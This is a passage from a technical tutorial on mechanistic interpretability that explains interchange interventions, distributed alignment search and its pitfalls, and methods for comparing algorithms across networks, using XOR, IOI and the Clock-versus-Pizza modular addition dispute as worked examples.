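3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source, and make the same interchange intervention, or swap, on both sides. In the algorithm, copy the value of one variable from the source run into the base run. In the network, copy the matching activations.
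4. Compare the two outputs.

One algorithm for IOI first determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in the other position. In the base prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the repeated name came first and the answer is "Mary". The source prompt has "Mary and John" instead of "John and Mary", so the repeated name came second. When that value is copied into the base, the algorithm outputs the first name, "John". The swap succeeds if the network also answers "John".

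Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs, so even an IIA of 100% applies only to those pairs.

### Choose swaps that separate the rivals

Suppose one researcher thinks a neuron holds "A or B", the first intermediate value of the not-both formula for XOR. Another thinks it holds "A and not B", the first intermediate value of the one-alone formula. They predict different outputs if we copy this neuron's activation from the source 1,1 into the base 0,0.

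In the not-both formula, the swap changes "A or B" from 0 to 1 while "A and B" stays at 0, so the result becomes 1. In the one-alone formula, "A and not B" is 0 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the result stays at 0. Because the two predictions differ, a single swap rules out at least one of the two claims.

The next table gives the predictions for every such swap, with the not-both formula first and the one-alone formula second. Bold marks the disagreements.

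| Base | Source 0,0 | Source 0,1 | Source 1,0 | Source 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0, 0 | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | **1, 0** |
| 0,1 | **0, 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1,0 | 0, 0 | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | **1, 0** |
| 1,1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **0, 1** | 0, 0 |

We can find separating swaps without filling in the whole table by comparing which inputs give each variable the same value. "A or B" is 1 for (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and "A and not B" is 0 for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Copying a variable between inputs that give it the same value has no effect, so a promising pair is one where one variable differs and the other doesn't, such as (0,0) and (1,1).

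We then need to check that the change reaches the output. With 1,1 as the base and 0,0 as the source, "A or B" changes from 1 to 0, but "A and B" stays at 1, which keeps the output at 0. Both formulas predict 0, so swapping in this direction can't distinguish them.

The two formulas give different outputs on only six of the 16 swaps. If the neuron holds "A and not B" and the network follows the one-alone formula, the not-both formula still matches the network on the other ten swaps, giving it an IIA of 62.5%. In a larger task where two algorithms differ on only 2% of the swaps, the wrong one could score 98%. It is therefore best to report IIA separately for the swaps where the algorithms differ.

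Copying both intermediate values at once never distinguishes the formulas, because both then give the same answer, the one for the source. For the same reason, replacing a whole layer can show that the information needed for the answer passes through it, but not how the network computes the answer.

### When both pass in different places

In the four-neuron XOR network described earlier, h₁ and h₂ carry out the one-alone formula, and h₃ and h₄ carry out the not-both formula. Copying the value of h₁ from input 1,1 into the run on 0,0 leaves the output at 0, as the one-alone formula predicts. Copying h₃ between the same inputs raises the weighted sum from 0 to 2 and the output to 1, as the not-both formula predicts. These results are consistent because the two swaps overwrite different neurons. Each formula correctly describes part of the network, and neither is the only way it computes XOR.

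The two computations have to run in parallel. Neither pair of neurons could get its information from the other, because each formula's intermediate values are the same for two inputs that the other formula's values distinguish.

When a network runs two computations in parallel, each lowers the other's score because it still contributes to the output during a swap. For example, if we copy the value of h₁ from the run on input 0,0 into the run on 1,0, the one-alone formula predicts 0, but h₃ still contributes 1 to the sum and the output stays at 1. Over all 16 swaps, the one-alone formula matches the network 13 times (81%) when we copy h₁, and the not-both formula matches it 14 times when we copy h₃. Each formula matches all 16 times if we first set the other pair of neurons to zero. A formula that scores 81% can therefore correctly describe one of two mechanisms. A researcher who suspects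 this should repeat the swaps with the other mechanism's neurons set to zero.

Two algorithms predict different outputs for a separating swap. If the swap overwrites the same activations in the same way for both, they cannot both pass, because the network gives only one output. If both score 100% at the same location in the network, either the test included no separating swaps or the two alignment maps translated the swaps into different changes to the activations.

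### Let a search find the alignment map

A variable often has no neuron of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for it along any direction, or group of directions, in a layer. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the intervention, one rotates the base and source activations, copies the coordinates that stand for the variable, and rotates the result back. Let R be the rotation, I the identity matrix, and D a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The new activation is

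R⁻¹((I − D)R h_base + D R h_source).

For a single direction v of length 1, this means adding (v·h_source − v·h_base)v to the base activation. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 3) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The base's component along v is 2.6 and the source's is 3.0. The swap adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and gives (3.24, 1.32), which has the source's component along v and the base's component perpendicular to it.

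DAS learns the rotation R by gradient descent. It makes many swaps and adjusts R to raise the probability of the outputs that the algorithm predicts, while keeping the network's weights fixed. A pass is weaker evidence than it would be with a map chosen in advance, because DAS searches for directions that pass.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to look for where GPT-2 small represents the position of the repeated name. On prompts with new names, objects and sentence templates, swapping one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) flipped the model's answer 74.8% of the time. Replacing the entire residual stream there flipped it only 54.8% of the time. DAS had apparently found a direction with a stronger effect on the answer than the source prompt's full activations.

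### A flexible map can make any algorithm fit

DAS normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps, and networks may represent some information in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof covers swaps of values that some input produces, and it makes five assumptions:

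- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

XOR shows why such a result is possible. Suppose a layer has at least three neurons, its activations differ for all four inputs, and the rest of the network computes the right answers from them. A sufficiently flexible map can then assign those activations any new coordinates.

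| Input | A or B, A and B, spare | A and not B, B and not A, spare |
|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0,1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1,0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1,1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The spare coordinate distinguishes inputs that a formula merges. With the not-both coordinates, copying "A or B" from 1,1 into 0,0 gives (1, 0, 0), the coordinates of the input 0,1, so the network outputs 1. With the one-alone coordinates, the corresponding swap leaves the coordinates at (0, 0, 0), and the network outputs 0. Other swaps produce coordinates that belong to no input, such as (0, 1, 0) when we copy "A or B" from 0,0 into 1,1. The map can send these to any activation vector that produces the formula's output. Both formulas therefore pass every swap at the same layer, however the network computes XOR.

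Even if such a map exists, it may not be learnable from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps made from reversible neural networks. For IOI, they used an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps also fitted the algorithm, somewhat less well, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

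Their other main task asks whether two equalities have the same truth value, as in (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). They first trained a small network that solved it almost perfectly. The IIA of an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer when they used rotations, as though the network no longer used those variables there. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it also exceeded 80% on an untrained copy of the network.

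The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, since it assumes that the network solves the task. The likely explanation is that an untrained network's activations still contain the input. A powerful map can compute the variable itself from that input and insert activations that happen to produce the right output, so the score measures what the map has learned.

### Restrict the map, hold out inputs and run controls

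Allowing only rotations may not fully solve the problem. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of rotations rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, but it was sometimes higher, so even the rotations may have learned part of the task.

Researchers usually justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information along directions or in flat subspaces. Another justification is that the next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, so it can use a variable stored along a direction immediately, whereas a variable stored non-linearly would need further computation. Neither argument is decisive, because there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. An algorithm that fails with rotations may therefore still be the right one.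 Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for trading a map's complexity against its accuracy and recommend deciding case by case.

Testing on new inputs is easier to justify, because an algorithm that refers only to the order of the names should work for any names. When Sutter and colleagues used different sets of names for training and testing, their flexible map for IOI had low IIA on the test names. A random split had not exposed this failure because the same names appeared in both sets. The test inputs should therefore differ from the training inputs in whatever the algorithm treats as irrelevant. A map that has learned a general rule for the task will still pass this test.

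A third check is to run the same search on an untrained network, or on a trained one with some weights replaced by random numbers. The untrained network has learned no algorithm, so its score shows how well the search can do when there is none to find. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of one MLP in GPT-2 small with random matrices and found a direction that affected the answer even more than the one they had found in the original network. A high score on this control discredits the search, but a low score is only weak evidence in its favour, because training can make information easier to read without the network using it.

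Rival algorithms need the same kind of map, the same training data and the same amount of search. Otherwise, one may score better only because its search was better. It also helps to include an algorithm that nobody believes, because the test is too lenient if that algorithm passes too.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Swapping even a single direction can mislead. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this "interpretability illusion" with a network that turns a number x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, h₂ is always 0, and h₃ carries the input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying h₃ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. This second swap uses the difference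 in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally 0.

They report a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the layer 8 MLP, DAS found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds, but replacing all of that MLP's activations slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In a comparable test, the direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the removal.

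Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components may share a signal, so that three with a similar effect would together flip the answer reliably. Wu and colleagues reply that log-odds can exaggerate an effect, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves them. That is true, but the effect here is real. GPT-2 small typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on these prompts, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7% brings this down to between 6 and 7 to 1.

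Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts to change an answer, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues observe, this tests only the algorithm "give the source's answer", which fits any model that gives answers, and the direction would probably not work for other facts.

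Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions, including h₃ in the three-neuron network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and they left the remainder shorter. After rescaling, it is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the new activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore weakens their case, although they state in a footnote that it would strengthen it.

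The test still fails after rescaling, because the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction also points along (0, 2, 1) and so also gives 5. This network's output depends on only one direction, and the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in that case. Wu and colleagues are still right about the broader point that a direction can be faithful even if it overlaps with directions that later weights ignore, since activations normally vary partly in those directions.

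The choice of coordinates matters here too. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the three-neuron network can put the illusory direction in the place of the faithful one. Their conclusion about GPT-2 small therefore assumes that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units. They defend this assumption by citing earlier studies that found these components doing different jobs.

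### What later experiments add

Swaps can create activations that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The paper found departures from natural activations with several common methods, including DAS. A departure doesn't undermine a claim about a later computation if that computation ignores it, but it can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses.

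Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a swap can mislead even without a disconnected neuron, because any direction that separates the inputs can combine with any direction that steers the output. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second is −0.5 for both nouns, and the model writes "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. A swap from "woman" into "man" along the direction halfway between the two axes adds (1, 1) to (−1, −0.5), giving (0, 0.5). The model then writes "are", as if gender controlled whether the verb is singular or plural.

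If the second coordinate had started at −3, no rotation could have done this, because a swap along one direction can raise it by at most 1. A linear map whose axes aren't perpendicular has no such limit. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced strong effects of gender on verb number, while rotations produced weaker ones. This particular algorithm is wrong, because the unaltered model writes "is" after a singular subject of either gender.

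An addition algorithm with a variable for whether to carry a one is harder to dismiss, because it gives the right sums. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the same kind of map identified a plane in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B where such swaps worked. But removing the whole plane only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. A similar map could also turn the carry information into changes other than 10 in the sum, which we would not expect from ordinary addition.

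*Parasite Features* concludes that the model hardly uses the plane. But other components may have compensated for its removal. Accuracy was also slightly lower than after removing random planes (99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points), so the plane may contribute a little.

To measure how often searches find false pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful activation swaps depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. On this task, the distance between a swapped activation and the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying such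 successes.

A better detector holds later neurons within the ranges they show in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Using this method, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful swaps in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons leaving their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one task when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its range but the combination is unusual, so the low figures could be undercounts.

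DAS can exploit a false pathway, but there is little sign so far that it usually does so in the smaller unmodified models. Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on the claim. A swap that reliably changes the answer on new inputs supports the claim that one can control the model through that direction. To claim that the model itself uses the variable, one should also show that removing the direction harms the behaviour and that later components read it in ordinary runs.

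### Coarser and finer algorithms

Two algorithms may both pass because one is a less detailed version of the other. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines this relation by matching the variables of the coarser model to non-overlapping groups of variables in the finer one. A function converts the values in each group into a value of the matching coarse variable, and every coarse value must come from some combination of values in the group. Interventions on the coarse variable must also have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the group.

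In the equality task, one algorithm computes whether x₁ = x₂ and whether x₃ = x₄, then compares the results. Another stores only whether x₁ = x₂ and does the rest in a single step. The two are not rivals, because they give the same output under every swap of the variable they share. The finer algorithm can also be tested by swapping the value of x₃ = x₄, so it can fail where the coarser one passes.

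Neither XOR formula is a coarser version of the other, because each distinguishes inputs that the other merges. But "compute the answer, then output it" is a coarser version of both. Its single variable is 1 when "A or B" is 1 and "A and B" is 0, or, equivalently, when either value of the one-alone formula is 1. An algorithm this coarse will pass the intervention test somewhere in almost any network that solves the task, so a pass shows little about how the network solves it.

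### Decide what the result means

Researchers can compare two algorithms by listing the swaps on which their predictions differ. If there are none, they can check whether a function turns the variables of one into those of the other. If this works in only one direction, and the interventions match, one algorithm is a coarser version of the other. The finer one is worth reporting only if its additional variables have passed their own tests. If neither is a coarser version of the other, the two algorithms are equivalent under the chosen swaps, but a wider set may still separate them.

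If the algorithms predict different results for some swaps, run those swaps on new inputs, with the same restrictions and controls for both. If one algorithm passes and the other fails, the experiment has separated them. If both pass at different places in the network, test each with the other switched off, because the network may contain both. If both pass at the same place through different maps, the maps are probably too flexible, and the algorithms are equivalent only on the tests run so far. If both fail, the network may use a third algorithm, represent the variables in a form the maps cannot capture, or have a parallel mechanism that hides the effect of the swap.

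## Compare algorithms across separately trained networks

Two networks trained separately on the same task can differ in their weights and in how many layers and neurons they have, so researchers can't simply copy an activation from one into the other. One way to compare them is to propose an algorithm and test it on each network with its own alignment map. If both networks pass, they share that algorithm at that level of detail. But researchers have to come up with the algorithm first, which is hard for most of what language models do.

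In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. If their method works, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

### Equivalence through implementations

Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a fixed level of detail, and "implementation" for any circuit that the interpretation correctly explains. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

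If the earlier XOR network is reduced to h₁ and h₂, it implements the one-alone formula but not the not-both formula, so by this definition the formulas aren't equivalent. The full network implements both formulas, but this shows only that their sets of implementations overlap.

Algorithms in separately trained networks have to be compared at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share an interpretation, such as "compute the answer, then output it".

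### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample them with an algorithm called Congruity:

1. In each network, find components that the behaviour doesn't depend on.
2. Alter those components to make variants of the network, which should all still use its original algorithm.
3. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2. Check whether the activations of the first variant are at least as close to those of its sibling as to those of the outsider.
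4. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, and repeat both checks many times.
5. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of checks in which the siblings were closer, for networks 1 and 2 respectively. The score is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the networks have the same set of implementations, a sibling should be closer than an outsider half the time, which makes both shares 0.5 and the score 1. If siblings are always closer, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. Shares of 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.5.

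To measure distance, Sun and Toneva find the linear map that best predicts one network's activations from the other's, then do the same in the opposite direction. The distance is the larger of the two prediction errors. This measure can compare networks of different sizes and is unaffected by rotations of the axes. It also separates the two XOR formulas, because each merges inputs that the other distinguishes, so no map can recover one formula's values from the other's.

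### Tests on known algorithms and on IOI

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two check for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any two counts are equal.

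They turned each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 networks of various sizes per algorithm to respond to interventions as that transformer does. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. If networks with the same algorithm were closer to each other than to networks with a different one at least half the time, these averages mean that they were closer in about 79% of checks between sorting algorithms and 99.5% of checks between sorting and counting. Congruity can therefore detect partial similarity, such as a shared sorting step.

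This was a favourable test because training pushed each network to represent the intermediate values of its assigned algorithm. It also didn't cover the usual way of making variants, which is to alter components outside the circuit.

Sun and Toneva used that method on indirect object identification (IOI). Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads give when the names in the prompt are swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than the others, but the reason is unknown.

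These results match the earlier circuit studies, but the two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could lower the score even if their algorithms were the same. A better test would compare models from different families that share an algorithm, or models from the same family that use different algorithms.

The high scores within families are also a little surprising. Siblings here are copies of one model with some heads altered, so they should almost always be closer to each other than to a different model, giving a score near 0. The alterations may change the activations a great deal, or p₁ and p₂ may differ in a way the score does not show. Suppose all variants of network 1 have the same activations, while the variants of network 2 surround them, each at a distance of 1 from them and about 1.41 from one another. Then p₁ is 1, p₂ is 0 and the score is 1, although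 the two sets of variants have no member in common. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would show whether this happened.

Scores also need a baseline from the same experiment to be informative. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token, the average score over all tokens was 0.48, higher than the score between different sorting algorithms. Closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation scored well above this baseline, while articles and prepositions did not.

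### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva describe their theorems as necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence, based on the similarity of activations. This is too strong.

Their upper bound implies that two interpretations are close if the networks have similar activations and outputs, and if all the implementations of each interpretation resemble one another. An interpretation's "compression" is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. If each interpretation has a compression of 5, the bound is at least 10 however similar the activations are, so similar activations are then very weak evidence that the interpretations are close.

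Their lower bound is supposed to show that networks with very different activations cannot have nearly equivalent interpretations. According to this bound, the distance between the interpretations is at least

(d − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ)) / (L + 1).

Here d is the distance between the networks' activations, and Δ bounds the difference between their outputs. δ₁ and δ₂ bound the error of linear maps from each network's activations to its output and from its output to its activations. L measures how much a change in the circuit can change the activations.

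However, a lemma in the paper's appendix implies that this lower bound is never above zero. From network 1's activations, we can calculate its output with an error of at most δ₁. Using this as an estimate of network 2's output adds an error of at most Δ, and reconstructing network 2's activations from that estimate adds at most δ₂. The same argument works in the other direction, so d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. Since distances are never negative, the theorem adds no constraint.

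Another theorem, about the Congruity checks, implies that when the interpretations are far apart, siblings will usually be closer, unless the siblings differ widely or a variant of the other network happens to have similar activations. These exceptions are hard to rule out in a language model, so the support for Congruity comes mainly from the experiments.

### Circuits and linear maps as weak points

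Computing congruity requires a circuit, or at least a list of parts that don't matter, and a network may contain several circuits for one task. Suppose a circuit search on two identical copies of the four-neuron XOR network returns h₁ and h₂ for one copy but h₃ and h₄ for the other. We then set h₃ and h₄ to zero in the first copy, and h₁ and h₂ to zero in the second. Siblings now have identical activations, but no linear map can convert the activations of one copy into those of the other. Congruity is therefore 0, the lowest possible score, even though the two networks are identical.

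Sun and Toneva point out that Congruity doesn't require a minimal circuit, only components that are individually unimportant. This makes the search easier, but altering all those components together can stop the network performing the task. In the XOR network, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are each unimportant by this test, but removing all three makes the output always 0. Researchers should therefore check that every variant still performs the task, and repeat the comparison with any other circuits they find.

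Linear similarity can also miss differences, because networks can have the same activations but use them differently. Suppose two networks have identical activations in neurons h₁ to h₄, but one computes its output from only h₁ and h₂, using the one-alone formula, and the other from only h₃ and h₄, using the not-both formula. Altering the unused neurons before the comparison, as Congruity does, can expose this difference if the circuits have been identified correctly.

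Two networks that use the same algorithm can also score as different under this measure. If one network stores an angle in degrees and another stores its sine and cosine, a linear map can't convert one form into the other exactly, even if both networks then perform the same steps. Scale can also matter because the formal definition doesn't allow the linear maps to lengthen any vector. Rescaling a ReLU neuron would therefore count as a change, even though the network's output stays the same. Scaling the activations to a common size first would help with this, but using a more flexible map would again risk having it learn the task itself.

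### Clock and Pizza

Researchers can also disagree about whether two networks share an algorithm even after writing down the candidate algorithms. The best-known case is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after dividing by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and concluded that modest changes in architecture led the networks to learn different algorithms.

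Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. A network normally uses several circles with different frequencies.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

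It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Its angle is half the angle of the answer, and a midpoint can lie on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t and doesn't change when the point moves to the opposite side. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for each answer is then approximately

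|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

On a 12-hour clock with a frequency of 1, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza algorithm gives it about 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are further apart on the circle. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores 0. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

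Zhong and colleagues classified a network with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, as Pizza, and one with ordinary learned attention as Clock. They used two main measurements to distinguish the two.

Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to the embeddings (the vectors that represent a and b) affect the output scores. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a change to either one has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with learned attention.

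Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b. It is the average standard deviation within these groups, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on a − b, as in the Pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

"The Clock and the Pizza" isolated individual circles in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting output scores with the Clock and Pizza formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a formula unless competing formulas fit worse.

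When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from constant to learned, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. The classification also leaves out many networks, because only about 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

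### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) accepts that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute their features very differently, but argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder limits the number to an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and only one number in this range belongs to both cosets.

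McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with "approximate cosets", which are groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. The neurons for each frequency give high scores to a group containing the right answer and some wrong ones. The wrong answers differ between frequencies, so the right answer gets the highest total when the network adds the scores together.

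They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, their formula implies that five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores more than 0.5 above every other answer, out of a maximum of 5. This calculation uses the Clock algorithm's scores, which don't include the factor that lowers the scores for some input pairs in the Pizza algorithm.

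The networks they trained support this account. The number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted, and in multi-layer perceptrons with up to four layers, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves in a and b did not reduce accuracy. In deeper transformers, these waves were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b.

The abstract algorithm includes both Clock and Pizza, so evidence for it can't distinguish between them. It is still more specific than "compute the answer, then output it", because it excludes a network that memorised the addition table.

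### The reanalysis of the Clock networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm through equivalent representations. They group the neurons in the first perceptron layer by frequency and study each neuron's value before ReLU. This value is approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ differ from neuron to neuron.

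If φ = ψ for every neuron in a group, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

The group's inputs then depend only on the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. Plotting these inputs for all pairs of numbers gives a filled disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the inputs depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, and the plot is a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions. The Clock algorithm would instead produce a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point.

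Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined two models released by Zhong and colleagues, one Clock and one Pizza. Both produced a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. In both, the neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their theorem can't establish this by itself, because it assumes a form for the neurons that rules out the Clock algorithm. The disc in the released Clock model is much stronger evidence.

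The two types of network are therefore the same by some measures and different by others.

| What one compares | Constant and learned attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same |
| Combining approximate cosets from several frequencies | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the inputs to first-layer neurons | Same in the two released models that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined |
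| Effects of small changes to the embeddings of a and b | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Dependence of the right answer's score on a − b | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |

The networks could share a disc even though their gradients differ. The disc describes activations on real inputs, while the gradients describe the effect of slightly changing an embedding, which can move it off the circle. For example, a term proportional to the embedding's length minus 1 would be zero for every number on the circle but would still affect the gradients. The networks could therefore be alike on every real input but respond differently to interventions.

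The difference in distance irrelevance is harder to explain, because that measurement uses only real inputs. A point's distance from the centre of the disc depends on a − b, but the right answer's score in the learned-attention network barely depends on it. Later parts of that network might compensate for the dependence, or the dependence might average out over several circles. Attention might also supply part of the answer by a route that bypasses these neurons.

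Networks that fit the shared account can still contain different shapes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in a perceptron that receives the sum of the two embeddings, but a torus in one that receives them side by side. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc by adding coordinates, but the best linear map back recovers only half the variance. A two-way linear comparison like the one in Congruity would therefore count these networks as different, although they run the same algorithm at the level McCracken and colleagues describe.

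The two 2025 papers replying to Zhong and colleagues come from largely the same team, so they are not independent confirmations. The dispute shouldn't count as settled, because it is unclear whether Zhong and colleagues accept the reanalysis.

An interchange intervention could help to determine whether a learned-attention network uses distance from the disc's centre to choose its answer. On a 12-hour clock, one could copy the inputs of the frequency-1 neurons from the run on 6 + 7 into the run on 10 + 3. Both sums are 1, so the copy would change nothing under the Clock algorithm, but under the Pizza algorithm it would raise that frequency's score for the right answer from about 0.26 to 0.97. If the score rose, that would support the reanalysis. If it stayed the same, the network would contain the disc without relying on that distance.

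## Compare two feature dictionaries

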